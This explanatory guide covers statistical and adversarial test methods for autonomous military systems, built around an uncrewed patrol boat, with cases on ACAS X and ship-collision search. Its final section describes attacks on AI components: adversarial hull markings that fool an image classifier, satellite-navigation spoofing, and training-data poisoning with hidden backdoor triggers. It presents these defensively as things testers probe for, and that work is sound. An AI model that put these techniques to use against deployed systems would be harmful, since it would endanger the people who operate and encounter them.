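The outcome of an encounter also depends on what happens after it starts. A gust or a sudden turn by a fishing boat can come at any moment, and a gust that is harmless at 300 metres may cause an unsafe approach at 60. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore makes the sampling depend on the system's current state, so that the simulator can make a disturbance more likely when it could cause a failure. On four test systems, the method's estimates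 were more accurate than those from ordinary sampling and existing importance sampling methods.

### Designed experiments

All this assumes that the evaluator already suspects that fog and dense traffic matter. The evaluator can find out which conditions matter by running a designed experiment. This involves choosing four factors, such as visibility, light, traffic and sea state, giving each a low and a high setting, and running the boat in all 16 combinations. With 50 runs of each combination, the evaluator can compare 400 foggy runs with 400 clear ones, and can use the same 800 runs to compare night with day. Changing one factor at a time would need more runs for the same precision.

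Testing one condition at a time would also miss interactions between conditions. In an invented example, the boat's closest distance to other vessels averages 200 metres in clear weather and light traffic, 180 metres in fog alone and 170 metres in dense traffic alone. Adding the two reductions gives an expected 150 metres when both are present, but the measured average is 90 metres. Recording distance as well as pass or fail also helps, because it shows how close the boat came to failing even in runs where it didn't fail.

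Each added factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, and a later section explains how to cover them when there are too many to run. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), research for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes three precautions. Testers randomise, which for the boat means shuffling the order of live trials so that the foggy ones aren't all run at dawn by a tired crew. They repeat runs to measure the natural variation, and they use blocking, which means comparing like with like, for example by testing every condition on each of two hulls in case one steers better. In a simulator that always returns the same result for the same inputs, a repeat is useless unless the evaluator changes the random gusts and traffic.

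Freeman and colleagues also recommend Poisson regression for failure counts, because ordinary regression handles small whole numbers badly. Poisson regression estimates how many times higher the failure rate is under each condition, so an evaluator might find that fog multiplies the boat's rate by 20 and darkness by 3. However, the average failure rate across a designed experiment differs from the rate in service, because the design puts half the runs in fog. The evaluator must therefore reweight the results by how often each condition occurs in service, as in importance sampling.

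### Surrogate models

If each run takes an hour on a detailed simulator, even a few thousand runs may be too many. The evaluator can then fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the simulator's result from the conditions. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The evaluator runs the simulator a few dozen times, fits the surrogate, and uses it to choose each further run, usually where the prediction is uncertain or close to the threshold between passing and failing. After a few hundred runs, the evaluator can query the surrogate millions of times in very little computing time.

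The method depends on similar conditions producing similar results, which is doubtful for learned components. A Department of Defense web page on AI testing says that machine-learning systems often change chaotically when their inputs change slightly, and that no theory justifies interpolating between test points. A classifier may recognise a trawler at 400 and 420 metres but miss it at 410.

A surrogate can also be accurate overall and still miss too many failures. If it predicts 99.9% of real encounters correctly, but the remaining 0.1% are failures that it predicts as passes, it misses 10 failures in every 10,000 encounters, ten times the rate the patrol boat is allowed. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends watching for overfitting, in which a surrogate matches the runs used to build it but predicts new ones badly. It also warns about large numbers of conditions.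 Two conditions with ten settings each have 100 combinations, but eight have 100 million, so a few hundred runs would leave almost all of them untested.

### A runway detector for an autonomous aircraft

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The researchers generated the images with a commercial flight simulator, varying the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

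The runs were chosen in 333 rounds of three. In each round, one run explored conditions where the surrogate was uncertain, one refined the boundary between success and failure, and one came from the region where the surrogate predicted failure. All three kinds of run were necessary. On a test problem with a known answer and a budget of 90 runs, the estimate was wrong by 94% when runs only refined the boundary, and by less than 4% when using all three kinds.

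The network missed the runway in 571 of its 999 runs. This 57% overstates its failure rate because the method searches for failures. Moss and colleagues then used the surrogate to predict the result for each combination of conditions on a 500 by 500 grid, and weighted the predicted failures by how often an aircraft would meet those conditions. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or about 1 in 170. The estimate stabilised after just over 400 runs. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 6 failures in 999 runs, too few for a precise estimate.

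The calculation was accurate on three artificial problems where Moss and colleagues knew the true failure probability, with 999 runs giving estimates within 1% of it. The true value for the runway detector is unknown, and Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the operating conditions they assumed. They assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees and that the system needs to detect the runway more often at short range. They suggest learning the real pattern from flight data and checking the simulator by flying a selection of the safer test points.

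The figure applies to single images, so it is not the chance of a failed landing. It also doesn't account for weather, time of day or different airports. Even so, in 2023 the work was supplementing the traditional software evidence in the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The aircraft's developer, Xwing, funded the research and employed two of the four researchers, which is a reason to repeat the work independently before relying on the figure.

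### Combining cheap runs, expensive runs and live trials

An evaluator can combine a fast, crude simulator with a slower, more detailed one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested automated driving software with pairs of simulators, one of which was between 1.8 and 4 times faster than the other. They first ran a sample of scenarios in both and trained a model to predict when the two would give the same result on whether the car failed. They then used the faster simulator wherever the model predicted the same result, and the slower one everywhere else. Compared with using the slower simulator alone, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures that were confirmed in the slower simulator, with 31% fewer runs of it.

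This is a search for failures and gives no failure rate. For a rate, the evaluator can use the expensive runs to correct the cheap ones:

corrected rate = rate in all the cheap runs + average difference in scenarios run both ways

Suppose the patrol boat fails in 4% of 100,000 runs of a crude simulator, in fog with dense traffic. The evaluator repeats 1,000 of those scenarios in a detailed simulator. The boat fails only in the detailed simulator in 12 of them, and only in the crude one in 2. That is a net 10 extra failures in 1,000 runs, so the evaluator adds 1 percentage point to the crude rate and gets 5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 3,300 detailed runs alone. The gain depends on how often the simulators agree, and if they disagree often enough, the crude runs don't make the estimate any more precise.

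Live trials could in principle correct the detailed simulator in the same way, but there are rarely enough of them. Freeman and colleagues instead use Bayesian inference, which updates an estimate based on earlier evidence as new data arrive. They apply it to developmental and operational test data from the Army's Stryker armoured vehicles. Because the two kinds of test differ, an analyst can give the earlier, developmental results less weight. Seif and colleagues note that methods for combining evidence of different fidelity still need adapting to AI.

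The weight given to the simulated runs can decide whether the boat passes. Suppose the testers stage their 100 live encounters in fog with dense traffic, and the boat makes 15 unsafe approaches. If they pool these encounters with the 5,000 simulated runs, which included 250 failures, the combined rate is 5.2%, and the boat still seems to pass. If they count the 5,000 simulated runs as only 100 live ones, the combined rate is 10%, which is exactly the boat's limit, even if the boat never fails in ordinary conditions. If they use only the live trials, the rate is 15% and the boat fails.

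Freeman and colleagues describe a way to estimate the weight from the data. It requires much more computation, but should reduce the simulator's influence when simulated results differ this much from results at sea. Analysts who set the weight by judgement instead should do so before the live trials.

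## Choosing which edge cases to test

The patrol boat's estimated failure rate came entirely from encounters in fog with dense traffic, which the evaluator already suspected were dangerous. There may be other dangerous conditions that nobody has considered. An evaluator needs a systematic way to list edge cases across the operating envelope and decide which to test first, because the budget will not cover them all.

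### Dividing the envelope into factors and levels

The usual first step is to break the envelope into factors, as in a designed experiment, and give each factor a few settings, called levels. Visibility, for example, might have the levels clear, haze and fog. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems suggests looking for factors in weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, and it lists about ten for weather alone. It puts the possible combinations of conditions at "billions to trillions". Just 20 factors with three levels each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

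For the patrol boat, an evaluator might choose ten factors: visibility, light, rain, sea state, traffic density, the type of vessel met, that vessel's behaviour, camera condition, satellite navigation quality and the quality of the link to the operator.

The choice of levels matters as much as the choice of factors. If vessels are classed only as small, medium or large, a tug towing a barge counts as medium, and the tests may never include one. Forty types of vessel would avoid that but produce far too many combinations. Boundaries between levels are more useful where the boat's behaviour is likely to change. If the boat needs 300 metres to turn away from an obstacle, the difference between 250 and 350 metres of visibility matters more than the difference between two kilometres and five.

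### Comparing training data with the field

Learned components often fail on inputs that were rare in their training data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, notes that for many AI models, theory gives little guidance on how they will behave when field data are noisy or corrupted. It adds that the models are often brittle and fail in ways that are hard to foresee.

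An evaluator can look for these gaps by comparing two sets of data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) describes data by the combinations of settings they contain. Suppose recordings from the port where the boat will serve contain 300 different pairs of conditions, such as a fishing boat at dusk, and 30 of those pairs never occur in the classifier's training data. The gap is 10%, and the 30 missing pairs are candidates for testing. The evaluator can make this comparison without access to the model, which is useful when the developer owns it.

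Cody and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to show that combinatorial coverage can identify test sets that stress a model. Handwritten digits are very different from ships in the rain, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison also requires someone to label each recording with its visibility, traffic and so on, and it can't reveal gaps in conditions that nobody labelled.

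### Incident records, operators and intelligence staff

Accident and near-miss records are especially useful because they describe events that really happened. Each one can produce many related tests. The evaluator works out the conditions at the time, rebuilds them in the simulator, and then varies them one by one. Reports on crewed ships need some adapting. If a report blames a tired watchkeeper, for example, the evaluator tests whether the uncrewed boat's sensors and steering would have coped with the same situation.

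Near misses are more common than accidents, but crews don't report all of them. An evaluator can find more by searching ships' transponder tracks for very close passes. Many small craft carry no transponder, though, so the tracks leave out some of the vessels that are hardest to see. The developers may also have used the same published reports to design the boat, so it makes sense to keep some incidents back for testing, just as testers hold back data from the developers of a classifier.

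Operators know how troops will use a system, which may not be how its designers intended. The Department of Defense guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out ways to do it with the same bomb. A human crew can adapt its tactics, but according to the guidebook, testers of autonomous systems will probably have to prove that the system can adapt too. The patrol boat's operators might plan to leave it at anchor as a lookout, or send it through a fishing fleet at night, and the requirements may not cover either use. One speaker told the National Academies committee that developers should talk to operators at the start of design.

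Intelligence staff can add an opponent's capabilities, such as jamming satellite navigation or disguising an attack boat as a fishing vessel. Both groups tend to remember recent and dramatic events, so it's better to interview people separately, before showing them the existing list.

### Random variation

Domain randomisation, which engineers used to train the X-62A's missile-evading agents, can also produce test cases. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends varying the surroundings, such as lighting and weather, and the system itself, such as sensor noise and the limits of its motors. The simulator can then generate thousands of situations that no one would have bothered to write down.

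The guidebook warns that setting realistic ranges takes expertise and that the randomisation can be biased. If the simulator draws visibility evenly between zero and ten kilometres, only 3% of its runs will have visibility below 300 metres. If it draws rain and visibility independently, it will produce downpours in clear air, and engineers may waste time on failures that could never happen at sea.

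### Combinatorial coverage

Ten factors with three levels each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. But there are only 45 pairs of factors, each with nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 pairwise combinations. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every pairwise combination at least once.

A smaller case shows how this works. Four factors with three levels have 81 combinations and 54 pairs, and these nine tests cover all the pairs:

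| Test | Visibility | Light | Traffic | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | sparse | calm |
| 2 | haze | dusk | medium | calm |
| 3 | fog | night | dense | calm |
| 4 | clear | dusk | dense | choppy |
| 5 | haze | night | sparse | choppy |
| 6 | fog | day | medium | choppy |
| 7 | clear | night | medium | rough |
| 8 | haze | day | dense | rough |
| 9 | fog | dusk | sparse | rough |

Each test covers six pairs of conditions, so nine tests cover 54 pairs with no repeats. For example, test 3 combines fog with dense traffic, and test 7 combines night with a rough sea.

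With ten factors, some repetition is unavoidable. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists 14 tests for the smallest known array, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the exact minimum. An evaluator can therefore try every pair of settings with about 1 in 4,200 of the possible combinations.

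Finding the actual tests can take some work. Colbourn's standard online tables, discontinued in 2025, gave the sizes of the best arrays but not the arrays themselves. Grömping (2026) points to archived copies of the tables in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* and is writing software to build many of the arrays. NIST, the US standards institute, offers almost 22,000 ready-made arrays, but Grömping warns in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some are substantially larger than necessary.

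Real envelopes also contain impossible combinations, such as sun glare at night. Deleting a test that includes one may leave several other pairs untested, so the evaluator has to exclude impossible combinations when first building the array.

### What pairwise testing misses

The nine tests never combine fog, dense traffic and a rough sea, and they cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. The 14-test array for ten factors covers at most 52% of its 3,240 triples, so it could easily miss a failure that needs three particular settings. Covering more factors at a time takes more tests. In the table from Colbourn and colleagues, the smallest known arrays for ten three-level factors need 45 tests to cover every triple, 159 to cover every set of four, 483 for five and 1,449 for six.

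Pairwise testing can also miss a failure even when it includes the pair of conditions that causes it. The method comes from software testing, where the same inputs usually give the same result. The patrol boat makes an unsafe approach in about 5% of simulated encounters in fog with dense traffic, so a single test of that pair has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The evaluator would need 59 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating the whole 14-test array 59 times, with different gusts and traffic each time, takes 826 runs. Recording the boat's closest distance in each run would give an earlier warning than counting failures.

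Covering arrays are most useful when each test takes a lot of time or money. If the evaluator instead picks levels at random, with each equally likely, 14 tests will cover about 81% of the pairs on average, and about 77 tests are needed for a 95% chance of covering them all. Running 77 tests instead of 14 makes little difference in a fast simulator but could add two months to trials at sea.

### How many factors interact in real failures

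Studies by NIST and others found that most software failures involve only a few interacting factors, as *On the covering array number of 3-uniform qualitative independence hypergraphs* reports. In the systems NIST examined, one or two factors caused 97% of failures in medical devices but only about 70% in a web server, and no failure needed more than six. These figures cover only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that needed eight factors would be less likely to occur and harder to diagnose, so the studies may undercount such failures.

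A plausible reason for the pattern in conventional software is that programmers write branches that depend on only a few factors. A NIST presentation (2016) notes that interactions affect the path a program takes. The condition "if the radar is off and the speed is above ten knots" depends on two factors, and few programmers write conditions with eight. A neural network has no such branches. Its output depends on thousands of pixels at once, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to involve six factors or fewer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes traditional comprehensive testing as infeasible for many AI components.

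Tests of self-driving software confirm that combinations of factors matter, but they don't show how many factors those combinations involve. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) examined failures of Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulation and found that they rarely came from a single extreme factor. In one scenario, failures developed from situations where a collision still seemed more than 30 seconds away. A list of only extreme conditions would have missed those situations. The failures mostly reflected weaknesses in planning and control, so they provide little evidence about image classifiers.

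For classifiers, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that coverage predicts errors better when combined with metric learning, which learns from data how similar two examples are. This suggests that human categories only roughly match the differences that affect a classifier's errors. Two foggy pictures may look alike to an evaluator but have very different representations in the network. Pairwise coverage is still worth having for learned components because it takes so few tests, but the NIST figures don't justify claiming that it will catch 70% or 97% of their failures.

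A reasonable compromise is to cover the most important factors more thoroughly. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) did this for a simulated car that had to avoid a collision. Its array covered every triple of four factors, including the car's initial speed and the pedestrian's speed, and every pair of the others. An automated search then started from the tests that came closest to failing. For the patrol boat, covering every triple of visibility, light, traffic and sea state takes at least 27 tests, compared with 45 for every triple of all ten factors.

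### Cases nobody thought of

A list of edge cases contains only what people thought of, and the worst failures may be ones that nobody imagined. Covering arrays partly address this problem. One of the 14 tests might send the boat towards a ferry that slows down unexpectedly, at dusk, in rain, with salt on the camera and a poor link to the operator. That combination would be tested even if nobody had a reason to fear it. A coverage table also shows untested pairs as empty cells, whether or not anybody has linked them to a hazard.

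But people still choose the factors and levels. If towed barges aren't in the list of vessel types, no array will include one. Random variation has the same limit, since a simulator can only vary what its programmers put into it.

Evaluators can use real recordings to find scenarios they have missed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues developed for automated vehicles. One measures how much of the operating envelope a set of recorded scenarios covers. The other measures how much of the recorded driving fits into the evaluator's catalogue of scenarios, so it tests the catalogue itself. Suppose people sort 2,000 recorded encounters from the patrol boat's port into the existing categories and 60 don't fit. The catalogue covers 97% of the data, and those 60 show what it lacks.

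The evaluator has to sort encounters carefully, because recording a tug and its barge as two separate vessels puts the encounter in an existing category and hides the gap. The boat's own classifier makes this mistake in the tow-line scenario, so the evaluator shouldn't use it for the sorting. A few months of recordings will also contain few of the events that happen once in ten years.

### Ranking the cases

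After listing the edge cases, the evaluator has to rank them, usually by how likely each case is, how much harm a failure would do, and how uncertain the evaluator is about the system's behaviour. The table gives invented figures for five patrol-boat cases, with harm on a scale from 1 (a scrape) to 100 (several deaths).

| Case | Times met per 10,000 encounters | Harm from a failure | Estimated chance of failure | Plausible range |
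|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in the camera | 400 | 10 | 0.01% | 0–0.02% |
| Fog with dense traffic | 10 | 20 | 5% | 4–15% |
| Tug with a barge on a long line | 5 | 50 | 2% | 0–50% |
| Jammed satellite navigation | 1 | 30 | 10% | 5–30% |
| People in the water | 0.1 | 100 | 5% | 0–10% |

Multiplying the frequency, the chance of failure and the harm gives the expected harm. For fog with dense traffic, this is 10 × 5% × 20, or 10 points per 10,000 encounters. The tow scores 5, jamming 3, people in the water 0.5 and low sun 0.4. The order depends heavily on the rule:

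| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | low sun | fog | tow | jamming | people |
| Severity | people | tow | jamming | fog | low sun |
| Expected harm | fog | tow | jamming | people | low sun |
| Uncertainty (width of range) | tow | jamming | fog | people | low sun |

Ranking edge cases by frequency favours everyday conditions, which ordinary simulation already samples well, while ranking them by severity favours disasters, including some so rare that no realistic result would change the decision to field the boat. Ranking by expected harm is a good way to decide what engineers should fix first, but it favours weaknesses that the evaluator has already measured. For example, after 5,000 simulated encounters in fog with dense traffic, the evaluator would learn very little from another thousand, but would still learn from live trials.

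Uncertainty is often the better guide to choosing the next test, provided that the result could change a decision. Testing encounters with tows easily meets that condition. If the boat failed in half of them, that alone would cause 2.5 failures in every 10,000 encounters overall, more than the boat is allowed from all causes together. The existing simulations might not reveal these failures. A tow line can be several hundred metres long, so the boat could cross it without coming within 50 metres of either vessel, and the simulator would record a safe encounter.

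A cautious evaluator who took the top case under each rule would leave out only jamming, the case an opponent would be most likely to choose. The frequencies in the table are for peacetime. If jamming affected 500 of every 10,000 encounters in a conflict, its expected harm would rise from 3 to 1,500, 150 times that of fog. The evaluator should therefore rank the cases separately for peace and war instead of averaging the two.

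### When to stop

Many test programmes stop when the money or time runs out. This is not dishonest unless someone presents stopping as evidence that the system is safe.

Another rule is to stop testing at a set level of coverage. Full pairwise coverage means that testers have tried every pair of the listed settings at least once. It doesn't show that the boat handles every pair safely, and it gives no failure rate. It also differs from code coverage, which measures how much of a program's source code ran during a test. As the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems points out, high code coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the tests of the whole system were adequate.

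Coverage can include what the system did as well as the conditions it faced. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for simulated driving tests, covers six dimensions, among them operating conditions, interactions, behaviour and type of failure. A set of tests that never provokes an emergency stop would therefore lose marks. The score is

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

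where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. If the tests cover every single category but only 80% of the pairs, and α is one half, the score is 90%. It would be 90% whether the missing pairs were harmless or included fog with dense traffic, so an evaluator should always publish the missing pairs along with the score.

A third approach is to stop when further runs are unlikely to reveal new kinds of failure. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this chance from their wartime codebreaking. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 2,000 randomised runs reveal 25 kinds of failure and six of them occurred only once, the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. This works only if the runs are random draws from the same mix of conditions, so it doesn't apply to a covering array.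 The estimate also doesn't apply to the system in service unless the mix of conditions there is the same.

Stopping when no new kinds of failure have appeared for a while is less reliable. Suppose testers stop after 300 runs in a row without a new kind of failure. Even if 1 run in 100 would still reveal one, they would stop after about 1,900 runs on average.

After retraining, the list of cases is still useful, but the boat has to be tested on them again. A 14-test array is small enough to run after every update. Combinations that remain untested can become limits on use. For example, if nobody has tested the boat in fog with a poor link to its operator, its commander can forbid using it in those conditions, but the rule works only if the boat or the operator can recognise them in time.

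## Stress-testing with automated search and human attackers

An automated search uses the results so far to choose the next run, unlike the patrol boat's 14-test array, which stays the same whatever the first test shows. After a near miss, for example, the computer runs more encounters like it. Human attackers work in much the same way, but they are more imaginative and make far fewer attempts.

### Boundary search

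In a boundary search, the evaluator looks for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. Suppose the patrol boat always passes a crossing ferry safely when visibility is 10 kilometres and always comes too close when it is zero. Finding the changeover point to within 10 metres would take about 1,000 evenly spaced runs, but only ten if the evaluator tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time. The midpoint method works only if there is a single changeover point and the same encounter always ends the same way.

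When several conditions vary at once, there is no single gap to halve. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for this problem. RAPT fits a Gaussian process, a type of surrogate model, to the results so far. It then scores untried combinations of conditions on how steeply the predicted performance changes there and how uncertain the prediction is, and simulates those with high scores. It uses both measures because a search based only on steepness would keep returning to boundaries it had already found, and one based only on uncertainty would spread its runs evenly. Afterwards, a clustering algorithm groups the runs by outcome and picks out neighbouring tests that ended differently.

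In one test problem, Mullins and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle that had to cross a 2-kilometre area to a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could move east or north, so six numbers described each test. The vehicle turned back if it estimated that the remaining distance was more than its battery could cover. RAPT recorded separately whether it reached the goal and whether it returned, because a vehicle can fail its mission without being lost. The researchers deliberately gave the vehicle naive decision rules so that there would be boundaries to find, which means the exercise tested the search method rather than a real vehicle.

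The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends boundary search for choosing live tests. If the simulated boat passes the ferry safely in 320 metres of visibility but not in 290, sea trials on both sides of the boundary would check the simulator where a small error could change the result. The guidebook also lists BEAST Mode, which explores boundaries by adaptive sampling, and the tool MARGInS. All these methods need a sufficiently representative simulation, and they can miss a small pocket of failures between the sampled points.

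### Adaptive stress testing

Unlike RAPT, which sets the conditions before a run starts, adaptive stress testing changes them during the run. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the search chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a gust or another vessel's turn, and the simulator computes how the system responds. Over many runs, a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns which sequences of disturbances end in failure.

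Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. A search that reported only failures like this would be useless, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Adding their logarithms gives the same ranking, so the score for a run is

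score = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ) + outcome

Here x₁ to xₙ are the disturbances, and p is the probability of each one given the situation at that moment. The outcome is a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. For the patrol boat, a pass at 80 metres might get a 30-point penalty because it is 30 metres outside the 50-metre limit, and a pass at 200 metres would get a 150-point penalty. The penalty lets the search make progress before it has caused any failures. The gap between the bonus and the penalties has to be large enough that an improbable failure always scores higher than a probable near miss.

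Suppose the search finds two ways to cause an unsafe approach. In the first, a gust, an early turn by a ferry and a late radar return happen in the same encounter, each with a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the three together score −6.9. In the second, a single freak wave with a probability of 0.00001 is enough, and it scores −11.5. If the two runs are otherwise equally probable, the search ranks the three ordinary disturbances higher because their combined probability, 0.001, is 100 times that of the wave. Engineers who consider one cause at a time could easily miss this combination, since none is alarming by itself.

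The most probable sequence doesn't always belong to the most probable kind of failure. If 500 different freak waves could cause the failure, each with a probability of 0.00001, their total probability would be 0.005, five times that of the three ordinary disturbances. The method is good at finding failures for engineers to diagnose, but the evaluator still needs sampling to estimate how often each kind occurs.

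### The ACAS X tests

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of a conflict and tells them how to respond, for example by climbing or descending. Lee and colleagues stress-tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They had only the compiled software and couldn't see its internal state, so their search chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds produced the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

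The seeds controlled how the simulated pilots chose to fly. The pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. The sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions from a statistical model based on US radar data and ran 2,000 simulations from each. Their search found near-collisions from 18 of the 100, while ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time. They also ran 1,000 simulations for each of 100 encounters in which three aircraft flew towards the same point, and found near-collisions in 25.

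Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then followed an instruction to climb, but the pilot's aircraft was now below the other one and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate, so they came closer together without gaining vertical separation. This happened because ACAS X coordinated the aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

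Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They ran both through the same encounters and rewarded the search for finding sequences in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. This is consistent with ordinary simulation, in which ACAS X was safer overall. But the search also showed where ACAS X was worse, which a comparison of average failure rates would not have revealed. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves them less time if an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

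### Recent searches on ships and drones

Researchers have since applied the method to flight management systems, automated driving and large language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to the patrol boat. The researchers used a search to steer two ships, aiming to make either of them collide with a third that had automatic collision avoidance. An earlier version with one attacking ship had produced only near-collisions.

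With two attackers, the search caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used to train it. Two other learning algorithms caused collisions in 58 and 54. Sitorus and colleagues then trained each algorithm five times, and the averages were 67, 65 and 52. The gap between the best two shrank from ten points to two, so most of the original gap was probably due to chance differences between training runs. This check took a lot of computing power, because a single run usually lasted more than five days on 64 processor cores.

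The algorithms also found different failures. In one situation, the ship under test was much faster than its attackers, and only the algorithm with the lowest average caused a collision, by approaching at a wide angle and then turning sharply. In another situation, it was the only one of the three that failed to cause one. An evaluator with the resources should therefore run several search algorithms and combine their findings.

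Some searches save computing time by using a surrogate to decide which tests are worth simulating. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how closely a drone would pass obstacles. Using its predictions raised the share of critical tests from about 10% to 42%. The network was trained on a single mission, and its predictions worked less well for missions with different flight paths. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reports that a search relying on a surrogate gets much worse when the real system behaves differently from the surrogate. The patrol boat's evaluators would face this problem after every retraining, because a surrogate fitted to the old steering software could direct the search to the wrong tests.

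### Unrealistic failures

An automated search will find failures that result from gaps in the simulation. Some of the ACAS X near-collisions happened because a simulated pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the system's instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

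Sitorus and colleagues tried to keep their attacking ships realistic. Each ship could choose at most five new waypoints, turn no more than 30 degrees at each, and had to keep moving towards its destination. The score penalised abrupt changes of course but also rewarded steering to intercept the ship under test. The 68 collisions therefore show what two ships could do when trying to cause a collision, which is a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

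An unlikely failure may be what the evaluator of a military system needs to know about. A fishing skipper is very unlikely to turn towards the patrol boat three times in a row, but a hostile one might well do so. If the search scores both by how often skippers do this in peacetime, it will discard the moves that an opponent would choose. It makes more sense to assign probabilities to weather, sensor noise and neutral traffic, and to constrain the opponent by limits such as how many boats it has, how fast they are and how much their crews can see.

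Someone still has to sort the failures that these tests find. Those that depend on an error in the simulator, such as a rudder that moves instantly, should go to the people who maintain it. Others may be physically possible but so rare that the programme accepts the risk. The developer shouldn't make this decision alone, because it has an incentive to dismiss embarrassing results as unrealistic. Evaluators should also keep the rejected failures and the reasons for rejecting them, because those reasons can stop applying. For example, a failure rejected because no pilot would fly that way should be reconsidered if the other aircraft could be uncrewed.

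### Testing against a deliberate opponent

An opponent can also attack the AI itself. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, describes several kinds of attack that testers should consider.

One test is to give an image classifier a misleading input. Small changes to an object or an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer. In a well-known experiment, a classifier mistook an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. For the patrol boat, testers would check whether markings on a hull could make the classifier identify an attack boat as a fishing vessel with high confidence. They would need to repeat the test at different distances and angles and in different light, because a pattern that works on a digital image may not work at sea.

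In sensor deception, the opponent interferes with what the system measures, for example by sending false satellite navigation signals. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) focuses on disturbances that would pass a drone's own integrity checks but seriously harm its mission. These are more dangerous than crude interference, which is likely to set off an alarm and trigger a fallback. Testers should therefore record both whether an alarm went off and whether the vehicle left its course.

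An opponent may also corrupt the training data. If this makes the model less accurate in general, testers can detect it with held-back data, unless the opponent has corrupted that data too. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. The National Academies say that testing every possible trigger is intractable. A square of 25 black or white pixels can form more than 33 million patterns, and the trigger could be larger, in colour or anywhere in the picture. The Academies recommend making the training data hard for an opponent to reach and monitoring the system's performance in service. Testers can plant a simulated backdoor to check that the monitor detects the resulting errors, but this doesn't show whether the model already contains a real backdoor.

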